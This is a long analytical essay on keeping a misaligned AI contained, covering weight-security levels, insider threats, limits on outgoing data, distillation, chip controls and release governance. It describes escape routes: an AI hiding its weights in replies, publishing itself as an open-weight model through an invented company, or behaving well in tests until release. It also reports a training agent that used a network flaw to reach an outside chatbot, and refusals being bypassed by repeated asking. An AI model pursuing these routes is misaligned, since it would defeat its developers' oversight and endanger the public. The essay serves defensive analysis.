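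Background checks are better at finding financial motives than ideological ones. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, said he did it for money, and investigators can look for debts and unexplained income. Ana Montes spied for Cuba from inside American intelligence for well over a decade because she objected to US policy in Central America. An employee who thinks it is cruel to keep an AI confined, or that the public needs a frightening demonstration, would be more like Montes. A developer could ask its staff about such opinions, but people who feared losing their jobs would learn to hide them, and might also stop reporting safety concerns.

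### Approval by two or more people

Another defence against insiders is to make sure nobody can act alone. At SL3, at least two people have to approve any change to sensitive code, and several people, including a senior executive, have to agree before anyone can copy the full weights. SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours before a change to the code that handles the weights takes effect. An attacker who has taken over two employees' computers therefore can't use them to propose and approve a change that takes effect overnight.

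*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest security level, recommends using technical means to enforce approval by more than one person. For example, a developer can split a cryptographic key between two people so that neither can use it alone.

Suppose 20 people can approve a copy of the model, and each has a one in ten thousand chance of being willing to steal it. The chance that at least one is willing is 0.2%. If their willingness is independent, the chance that at least two are willing is about two in a million.

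Two colleagues' willingness to steal a model may not be independent, because they talk to each other and may share a grievance. If a willing thief had a 5% chance of persuading a colleague to help, the chance of a successful pair would rise to about 100 in a million. That is fifty times the chance if the two decided independently, though still one-twentieth of the risk from a single person acting alone. A misaligned AI that could talk to both approvers might persuade them, so it would be safer to choose at least one approver who never uses it.

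Requiring a second approval slows routine work and could be dangerous in an emergency. The rule also fails if people approve requests without reading them, which they may well do when they trust their colleagues and have many requests to review.

### Limits on outgoing data

A developer can slow the theft of a large model by limiting how fast data can leave its network. A 2-terabyte model contains 16 trillion bits, which take about 4.4 hours to transfer at 1 gigabit per second and about 185 days at 1 megabit per second. The limit works even if the developer doesn't detect the theft, and it applies equally to a hacker, an employee and an AI trying to send out its own weights.

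At SL3, RAND suggests allowing a researcher who runs programs on the weights to take out one gigabyte of results a month. A researcher who used the whole allowance for theft would need about 167 years to remove the 2-terabyte model, and fifty researchers working together would need a little over three years. RAND advises developers to plan as if a thief needed at most a tenth of the data, because a partial or less precise copy might still be useful. On that assumption, the lone researcher would need about 17 years and the fifty would need four months.

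SL4 requires hardware that limits the total data leaving over all connections, and RAND gives 5% of the model's size per year as an example. For the 2-terabyte model, that is about 25 kilobits per second, or roughly 500 words of plain text each second. If each reply appeared at 50 words per second, the model could serve about ten people at once. Such a limit could suit a dangerous model that a few scientists use inside the company, but it would be far too low for a chatbot with millions of customers. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

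Limits on connection speed also work only if the model is large. At 1 megabit per second, a thief could copy out a 20-gigabyte model in less than two days, so if developers learned to make dangerous models that small, they would need other defences. A slow connection also doesn't stop anyone from carrying out a storage device, so the higher security levels require guards, searches and bans on phones as well.

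### Checking replies for hidden data

A company that sells access to its model has to send out a lot of text, and a thief who controlled the servers could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking replies. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to limit this kind of theft.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing partly at random from the likely options. The random numbers come from a starting number called a seed, so running the model again with the same prompt and seed should produce almost the same reply. Small rounding differences in the hardware can change which token the model picks, but in the experiments this affected only about 2% of tokens.

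The developer logs every prompt, reply and seed. A separate, trusted server then takes a secret random sample of the replies and works out which tokens the model should have produced. If a reply contains tokens that rounding differences are unlikely to explain, the server flags it and the security team investigates. A thief who wants to avoid detection can hide data only in the few places where more than one token would be acceptable.

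A thief who could freely choose each token from a vocabulary of about 150,000 could send about 17 bits per token. If only 2% of tokens allow a choice, and each of those has two acceptable options, the average falls to 0.02 bits per token, or roughly 0.1% as much.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations. They calculated the most data that any thief could hide in replies the server would accept, which is a more demanding test than trying particular thefts. For the largest model, the limit was less than 0.5% of the unrestricted amount, so a theft would take at least 200 times as long. A thief who could otherwise extract a 1-terabyte model in about a day would need more than 200 days.

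The paper gives the false alarm rate as below 1% in its abstract and as 0.01% in its introduction. The difference matters for a service that sends millions of replies a day, because staff who receive too many false alarms will start to ignore them.

Checking a finished reply takes less computation than generating it, because the server can examine all the tokens at once. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that checking is three to five times as efficient for short texts. A developer that checked a tenth of its replies would therefore need only about 2% or 3% more computation.

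The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The logs and the checking server must be trustworthy, the thief must not be able to predict which replies the server will check, and there must be no other way to get data out. The tests used ordinary prompts, and an attacker might find others that leave more room for hidden data. Most importantly for a misaligned AI, the method cannot detect a model that gives away its own weights as part of its normal behaviour, because the checking server would run the same model and get the same reply.

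### Hardware that keeps the weights sealed

Developers can encrypt weights in storage, but chips need them unencrypted to run the model. Confidential computing tries to protect the weights while they are in use. They arrive at the chip encrypted, and the chip decrypts them only inside a protected area where only approved programs can run. An administrator, or a hacker who has taken over the rest of the machine, sees only encrypted data.

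RAND's experts disagreed about much else, but they overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step. In 2024 the technology was not yet ready for everyday use with AI chips, and gaps remained in 2026. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on a separate processor to help protect their memory and check their programs, and that chipmakers do not promise protection against someone who physically attacks the hardware. A developer cannot fix this by itself, because it has to persuade a chipmaker to add the features early in a design, years before the chips are on sale.

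RAND's version for SL5 goes further by keeping the weights only inside tamper-proof devices, which would run the model and allow limited further training but have no way to output the weights. The companies that vouch for the identity of websites already keep their most important cryptographic keys in similar devices. But a large model is far bigger than a key and needs many chips that exchange data at great speed, and RAND knew of nobody who had built such a device for AI.

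Some protections against thieves and insiders still seem to be missing. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than twenty leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere ranked the field's most important needs. Confidential computing came fourth and a tamper-proof module for weights came eighth.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* applies the same idea to a whole building designed to run finished models at SL5. Some of its connections would let data travel in only one direction, and engineers would prove mathematically that the most critical components behave as intended. Operators would have to accept limited connections and software they could not freely change. Many AI companies would find that very hard because they update their products constantly.

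Sealed hardware would be the best protection against insiders, since even several people working together could not extract the weights. But a rival could still train an imitation on the model's answers or learn the ideas behind the model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that such ideas can leak in a brief conversation.

### A standard for the highest level

Thiergart and colleagues combine many of these defences in the first draft of their standard, dated March 2026. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants leading developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though this does not mean either company has agreed to adopt it. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips.

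The attacker it has in mind is formidable. It is equivalent to 1,000 people who are years ahead of public knowledge and can spend several years and up to $1 billion on the operation. The main requirements are:

- **Isolation.** The network on which the developer trains and uses its most dangerous models has no connection to the outside world. The weights stay in "weight enclaves" within that network, each in a single building, where only tested and digitally signed programs can run.
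- **Data limits.** Hardware caps the flow of data out of each enclave. Anything larger has to travel on an encrypted drive under guard.
- **Buildings.** The rooms follow American rules for handling top-secret intelligence, with no wireless devices and, wherever possible, no windows. Shielded racks weaken radio signals from the machines by a factor of ten billion.
- **People.** Every job has one of five sensitivity levels. Only people at the highest level may enter the secure rooms without an escort, at least two of them must be present at all times, and the developer screens them again every 13 months.
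- **Incoming data.** The developer holds all outside data in a separate area and checks it for content designed to sabotage a model. Thiergart and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

These rules would greatly change how developers work. Engineers could no longer try out code directly on the weights. Training one model across several distant data centres might become impossible, because the sites would have to exchange data on drives. The network could not serve the public. Thiergart and colleagues expect developers to accept these limits when a model becomes more valuable for AI research inside the company than for selling to customers.

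That could happen before the protection is ready. The draft cites OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028, which is also the earliest the task force hopes developers could reach SL5.

The draft doesn't yet include measures specifically for misaligned AI, though many of the defences against states would also help stop an AI from copying itself out. The draft suggests that a model inside an enclave could limit its outgoing data by sending out only plans for experiments, which weaker models would carry out. This would protect the weights well, but a misaligned model could do harm through the plans, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's example of Alice, who builds a machine she doesn't understand.

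Private companies may also be unable to vet their staff well enough, because they lack a government's powers and records. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether SL5 is possible without government help, but Gekker and colleagues say the threat from states exceeds what any single company can handle.

### Owners and governments

All these defences assume that the developer wants to keep the weights from getting out. The people who approve a copy are the developer's employees, so a board that wants to publish a model can tell them to approve the copy and replace them if they refuse. Under the draft standard, the developer's own chief security officer or site manager even certifies that a building is secure.

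RAND recognises part of this problem. Its 38 routes include access that leaders knowingly grant, perhaps in return for a secret payment. At SL4, it recommends that employees know whom to tell outside the company, such as the FBI, if they suspect a senior colleague of giving illegitimate access. Such reports could stop a corrupt executive who hides the deal from the rest of the company, but not a board that openly votes to launch a product, unless the launch is illegal.

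RAND also lists military takeover, and its references for physical attacks include the Myanmar army's move into the country's telecoms companies and the occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station. RAND warns that its analysis mostly assumes a foreign state acting in secret, and that a company will find it much harder to protect its weights from intelligence services that use their powers at home. A government can send officials with a legal order, and a developer that has relied on that government to vet its staff and warn it about spies will be in a poor position to refuse.

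If a model's weights existed only in sealed devices that could not output them, the owner could not publish them or hand them to an ally, even with a unanimous board. But the owner could still keep an ordinary copy made before the weights went into the devices, or connect the devices to the internet, a weapons laboratory or a power grid and let the AI act. An outside body could hold one of the keys needed to run the model, but only if the owner agreed or someone imposed the arrangement.

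Good security can therefore keep theft from adding to the number of holders, and it can prevent one employee from releasing the AI alone. It does not change how likely the rightful holders are to release it. If there were five holders, each with a 1% chance per year of releasing the AI, the chance that at least one would do so within ten years would still be 39%.

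## Does guarding one model help if others can build or copy it?

Even if a developer contains its misaligned AI perfectly, this protects the world only until someone else releases an equally dangerous one. If the developer contains its model for ten years but a rival builds and releases an equally dangerous one after seven months, containment has delayed the danger by seven months, and the remaining years of it achieve very little.

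Even if nobody steals the weights of a contained model, other actors can train an equally capable one, reproduce the contained model from its answers or its developers' ideas, or download a model that somebody has published. Containment therefore gains time, and how much depends on how fast the number of actors with such a model grows.

Another developer's equally capable model is not necessarily misaligned, but similar training methods may well produce similar faults. A developer that hasn't noticed such a fault has no reason to contain its model.

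### How far behind are the others?

In October 2026, the open-weight model best at hacking was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page on which the research group tracks such systems, it matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. (A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private.)

Other measurements differ. Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January, on an index that combines many tests. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April. The choice of tests probably explains part of the difference. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public and private tests and concludes that the gap is almost twice what the public tests show.

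It is also unclear whether the gap is closing. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that open-weight models' lag in hacking ability was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's October figure is at the upper end of the newer range.

Models that companies already sell are probably four to eight months ahead of open-weight models. A contained model might have a longer lead, because developers hold unreleased models that are well ahead of their public ones. If a contained model were six months ahead of anything on sale, open-weight models might take ten to fourteen months to match it.

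The first model to match a guarded one would more likely come from another closed developer than from an open-weight release. In Epoch AI's data from spring 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all scored between 155 and 160, and the uncertainty in each score was larger than most of the differences between them. The best open-weight model scored 152. So a company that contains its most dangerous model may have only a few months before it depends on the judgement of several competitors.

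### Falling costs

*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $10,000 today would cost $100 to $400 in two years. Other estimates it cites range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

These estimates all cover the cost of running models, not training them. In AISI's tests, for example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was released five months later, both solved some hacking tasks every time. At advertised prices, Claude cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28.

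Part of the fall in cost comes from newer models that do the same work with less computation, so a stolen copy of an old model would not become as much cheaper to run as new models of equal ability would. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the leading models from a year or less before. Scarce hardware is one of the main reasons few people could use a dangerous AI today, but that protection weakens quickly for any given level of ability.

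The cost of training matters more for the number of independent developers, and it falls more slowly. RAND reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. If the trend continued, a model that cost $1 billion to train could be matched for $125 million after two years, even if chips got no cheaper. After four years it could be matched for $16 million, which a great many organisations can afford.

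By then, the leaders would have moved on to models that cost far more. But a company that will never catch up with them can still build a model as capable as the one they decided was too dangerous to release.

### Copying a model through its answers

A company can use distillation to catch up with another developer sooner. It sends the developer's model (the teacher) many questions and keeps the answers, along with the reasoning if it is visible. It then trains its own model (the student) to produce the same answers. Protecting the teacher's weights doesn't prevent this, because the company doesn't need them.

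Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates, on admittedly patchy evidence, that distillation might let a company come close to the leading models' general ability with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. Narrow skills are easier to copy. DeepSeek used its R1 model to train versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and the version with 32 billion parameters scored 94% on a set of competition mathematics problems, against R1's 97%. On very hard science questions, that version scored 62% against R1's 72%, and a version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 34%.

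On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* names them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said the campaigns had gone on since at least late 2024 and formed the core of the companies' strategy. They described fake accounts, resellers who removed identifying details from requests, and systems that switched to another route whenever a provider blocked one, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, but did not say it had ordered them.

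AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* reports that China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and said that companies worldwide, including American ones, use distillation. In an earlier statement about Moonshot, translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment from The Next Web or other outlets.

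Both governments have an interest in the dispute, but the accusation is broadly credible because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had each reported similar campaigns in February. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it linked to three of the companies. A busy customer could easily make as many exchanges as the average account did, about 670, which helps explain why providers find the practice so hard to stop. It is much harder for an outsider to judge how much the copying improved the Chinese models.

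A model trained on another model's answers can learn only what those answers show. In July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But in a joint British and American test, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it much weaker at hacking. Given 41 real flaws in software that the Chrome browser uses, the leading American models gained full control of the target 20 times on average, and Kimi K3 never did. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Anthropic's filters could explain the gap. They block requests for advanced hacking, so a company that trained its model on Claude's answers would have found few examples to copy.

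If that is right, the protection was brief, because Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 a few weeks later. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat two leading American models at finding known flaws, and that among the models Z.ai tested, only those two did better at exploiting them. A developer can teach a model a missing skill directly by having it practise on tasks that a computer can mark. Epoch AI points out that reasoning also usually takes a lot of this trial and error, which the student's developer has to pay for itself.

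A distilled model may also lack some of the original's safeguards. Just Security cites research suggesting that distillation can weaken safety training while preserving much of the original's ability. Distillation also doesn't copy the filters that a company runs on its own servers.

A contained model is harder to copy. Outsiders cannot distil a model they cannot query, so if a developer keeps its AI away from customers, rivals would have to distil its weaker, public models instead.

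### Leaked research ideas

Rivals can also learn how a developer trained its model. RAND considers these methods harder to protect than weights, which are a large file that a developer can keep in one place. The methods may appear in code, documents, messages and on screens, and many employees may know them. If a method takes only two sentences to explain, the developer can't stop it from leaking by limiting how much data can leave its network.

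RAND lists 44 ways an attacker might obtain such ideas. The experts it consulted thought approaches through people were highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker. RAND's main remedy is to divide up the knowledge so that few employees understand the whole method. At the higher security levels, a developer might also have to restrict researchers' travel and contacts. That would slow the research and probably drive away some researchers, who would take what they knew with them.

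Sometimes knowing that a capability is possible is enough for a rival to reproduce it. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers built similar models within months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. A developer that announces what its contained AI can do likewise shows competitors what is possible and encourages them to build it themselves.

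RAND warns that stolen ideas could save an adversary years. Epoch AI is more sceptical, because ideas flow in both directions and a rival still needs the hardware to use them. If better methods halve the computation needed every eight months, as RAND's figures suggest, it takes about 27 months of research to offset a tenfold shortage of computing power. A company with a tenth of the leader's chips could therefore catch up by stealing the leader's ideas only if its own methods were more than two years out of date. A company with half the chips could catch up this way if its methods were just eight months out of date, so leaks matter most between developers that are already close.

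### Publishing the weights

If a developer publishes a misaligned model, anyone with enough hardware can have a copy within days, and releasing a corrected version doesn't change the copies people already have. The developer can also no longer watch for misuse, ban users or add new filters. The safeguards trained into the model give little protection. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

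There are still good reasons to publish models. Users can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it to their own work and rely on it without worrying that a company will change or withdraw it. Researchers outside the big companies can examine its inner workings and might find a fault that its developer missed.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models gave advocates of openness an example of an open model helping defenders. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker with leading closed models, but safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Because the model ran locally, the analysis also didn't send the stolen passwords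 in the records outside the company.

Hugging Face added that this was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, goes further in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, saying that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, thinks this is overstated because a criminal gang can change its tactics within a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

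The example supports publishing useful models more strongly than publishing the most capable ones immediately, because GLM-5.2 was good enough despite being four to seven months behind the best closed models in AISI's tests. Closed developers could also give verified defenders a version with fewer filters, but the passwords would still leave the defender's own machines.

Developers can get some of the benefits of outside scrutiny before they release a model's weights. Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, and by October Epoch AI was ranking it among open-weight models. A trial period like this is valuable for detecting misalignment if the developer is willing to cancel the release when partners find a problem, because no one can recall the weights once they are public.

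### Could an AI get itself published?

An escaped AI would need somebody to run it, and the largest models need a lot of expensive hardware. Goedecke, in *Powerful AIs might escape containment by releasing themselves as open-weight models*, suggests that the AI might obtain its own weights, upload them and announce a new model from an invented company, perhaps with a website to make the company look real. Hosting firms compete to offer strong open-weight models, so they would install it on their own chips, and customers would connect it to their tools. Its developer would probably recognise the model before long, but by then people in many countries would have copies.

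The second half of the plan is quite believable. DeepSeek was little known before its first open-weight release, and businesses adopt good free models quickly. Data centre owners would be glad to have the AI, so it would not have to hide from them.

Goedecke admits that getting hold of the weights, the first half of the plan, is probably the hardest part. With a strict limit on outgoing data, uploading a large model could take months, and a developer that noticed could stop it. The published copies would also be less free than "escape" suggests. They would not remember the plan, they would spend most of their time on customers' work, and any host that learned the truth could switch its own copies off.

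A misaligned AI could escape much more easily if it were built by a company that routinely publishes its models. It would need only to behave well in tests until the company published it. This would require no theft or fake company, and better security would not help.

### Can chip controls slow the spread?

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, mainly to preserve its lead. These controls matter for containment because they limit who can train a model as capable as the leading ones and who can run many copies.

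Some evidence suggests that they work. According to a Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security, the US had about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity in 2025 and China had 14%. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, which uses Chinese chips, has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. The head of Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

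On the other hand, Chinese companies have got round each new restriction by stockpiling chips, smuggling them, setting up front companies and renting computing power abroad. A senior US official said in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia chips. Chinese open-weight models have stayed within several months of the leading models despite the controls, though nobody knows how far behind they would be without the controls.

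It is hard to stop Chinese companies from renting chips by controlling exports to China alone, because the rented chips never enter the country. Just Security proposes forbidding American cloud companies from supplying DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax with computing power for training, and threatening foreign providers with sanctions if they fill the gap. Companies might evade even a strict ban, since Chinese technology companies under earlier restrictions set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks. A ban would also not affect chips that smugglers have already brought into China.

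In April, Epoch AI expected export controls to keep the gap from narrowing much for two or three years. It was much less sure about the years after that, when China may make better chips of its own.

Chip controls also don't affect most of a leading American company's closest rivals, which are other American companies that can buy as many chips as they can afford. The controls also become less effective at preventing developers from building a model of any given level of danger as training takes less computation. If the computation needed to train such a model halves every eight months, a control that cuts a developer's computing power to a quarter delays it by about sixteen months.

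To counter copying directly, the US agencies recommend that AI companies share information about suspected distillers and secretly give these users slightly altered answers. This could spoil the training of a model that learns from the answers, but The Next Web points out that a wrongly suspected customer would also get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

### What could developers do with the time?

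AISI calls the lag between closed and open-weight models "preparation time". While only a few companies have models with a dangerous ability, defenders can use those models to find and fix weaknesses in important software. But the fixes have to reach users, and a fix that is published before it reaches them shows attackers where to look. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could write working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users.

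The most valuable use of the extra time would be to find out what went wrong in the misaligned AI's training and how to prevent it. Suppose researchers have a 10% chance each month of finding a reliable fix. They then have a 47% chance of finding one within six months and a 72% chance within a year, so measures that double a six-month lead could be well worth taking. But the developer gains nothing from the extra months if it only locks the model away.

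The developer could use the contained AI itself to speed up this research. Epoch AI expects that companies with the most computing power will increasingly extend their lead in this way. But if the AI is misaligned, the researchers would be relying on a system they have little reason to trust to do work in which subtle errors might be hard to spot.

Other developers also need the fix before they release models with the same fault. Telling them about the fault would make them less likely to release a dangerous model by mistake, which security at the first company cannot do. But it could also reveal which training methods produced such a capable AI. The first company can reduce this risk by sharing the test that exposed the misalignment but not the training method, if the test works on models trained in other ways.

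## What rules can stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model?

Good security doesn't stop a company from releasing its own model. Someone else must have the authority to block the release, and how well that works depends on the evidence for blocking it and the penalty for ignoring the decision. Most of the rules that American developers faced in December 2026 were promises or requirements to publish a plan. Governments had the clearest power to stop a release, but a government might one day want to order a release itself.

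### OpenAI's reviews

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's development and use into three stages. During research, the company trains and tests the model on machines cut off from the internet. Staff then use it for their own work, and finally customers get it. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. OpenAI says it will stop the training or hold back the release if the evidence is insufficient.

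For containment, the first review matters more than the second. Once staff are using a model, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and computing infrastructure. OpenAI describes this step as a large change in risk. A misaligned model could then act on the outside world before the company decided whether to sell it. The reviewers rely mainly on test results. OpenAI tests for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions, and replays past coding sessions to see how the new model behaves in them.

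At OpenAI, executives have the power to refuse a launch. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, the top leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The group can advise against a launch but can't prevent one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was revising the framework, but under the November document the group still checks some decisions and the board committee still supervises.

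OpenAI can also halt a model that is already running. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the system itself fails. The system acts on the servers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no off switch.

The decision can take much longer than 35 seconds. On 20 September 2026, an AI agent in training used a flaw in the network settings to send a question to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. That is decent evidence that the company will accept some delay for safety, though an eleven-day pause is a much smaller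 sacrifice than never selling a finished model.

### What a safety case would have to prove

The reviewers' evidence could be a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any major run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) continues, but described full safety cases as an aspiration.

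*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) lists three arguments that a safety case for an AI typically uses. The developer can argue that the model is unable to do serious harm, that the safeguards would prevent harm even if it tried, or that it is unlikely to try. For a capable misaligned model, the first is false. The second may hold while the model is contained and fail once it launches, so a good case for keeping and studying the model doesn't justify selling it. A company that wanted to launch would probably rely on the third argument, which is the hardest to support with tests because a model trying to get out would have good reason to behave well in them.

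### How outside graders marked the companies

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI graded the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would have received 54%, so the low scores are only partly explained by the field being new.

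The frameworks were especially vague about who decides. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final say or a veto. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

Several companies also measured their risk relative to their competitors', which could weaken everyone's standards. Suppose a rule allows each new model to be up to 10% riskier than the riskiest one already on sale. Ten releases in a row could each follow this rule and together raise the risk to 2.6 times its starting level.

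These marks are for written commitments, and a company may sometimes behave better than its documents require, as OpenAI's pauses in 2026 suggest. But outsiders can hold a company only to what it has written down, and a promise that it "may consider" a pause is nearly impossible to break.

### Federal promises and federal power

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI. CGTN (2026) reports that the order told three federal bodies to set up a clearing house, in voluntary collaboration with industry, for finding and fixing software flaws. The order also called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Access to the model itself would give officials better evidence than a company's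 summary of it. But the order disclaims any licensing requirement, so it gives officials no power to block a release.

Companies and officials agreed on such a framework at the White House in August. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government did not publish the rules, which annoyed smaller AI companies.

The government had already used export controls to overrule a developer. According to the Lawfare article, the Commerce Department used them on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. This is the strongest example so far of an outside body overruling a developer's decision to release a model, and it didn't require a new AI law. But export controls are designed to keep technology away from foreign rivals, and without a published safety standard, a company can't know in advance what evidence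 would satisfy officials. Forcing a withdrawal also works only if the developer has not published the model's weights.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

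- The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment.
- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that managers fix the problems.

The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed that month to form its safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and each company should "aim to" have held a board committee meeting by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

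A company could therefore meet every December deadline and still launch a dangerous model in January, before its auditor had reported. Even if the auditor had finished and found the model misaligned, it could only tell the company. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

The accord also doesn't define who may be an auditor or what counts as independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that an auditor might have helped design the controls it is checking, or might agree to leave the main risks out of the inspection. Desai runs a company that sells such audits and would gain from stricter standards, but the accord does lack these definitions. OpenAI supports a California bill, AB 1405, that would set standards for AI auditors.

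A rule can require a model to be evaluated before release without letting the evaluator block it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed framework under which CAISI, the government's testing centre, would have to evaluate a model before release. CAISI could not block the model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed a deadline. If CAISI had the staff to test ten models a year and developers finished twenty, half of them would be released without a full evaluation.

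### California and the European Union

A California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and they can show that they comply by signing a code of practice.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Securing weights | The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from outsiders and its own staff | Signatories must set a security goal that covers outside attackers and insiders |
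| Models used only inside the company | The framework must cover them, and the state receives summaries of the company's risk assessments | Largely outside the Act if they never reach the European market |
| Can officials stop a release? | No | The European Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

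The rules on weights protect only against theft.

California's fine is also small for a leading developer. If launching a month early were worth $100 million in sales, a company that cared only about money would accept a $1 million fine. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what counts as a developer violating its own framework, and vague wording makes a violation harder to prove. A fine of 3% of turnover would be more serious, coming to $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion.

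### Use behind closed doors

Rules that apply only at launch miss some of the riskiest uses of a model. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026), published by the Brennan Center for Justice, argues that safeguards must also cover risky internal uses of advanced models. A company might never release its most capable model but still have it write the code for its successors, with access to the internet and the company's own systems. If the model were misaligned, it could do serious harm without ever being subject to launch rules.

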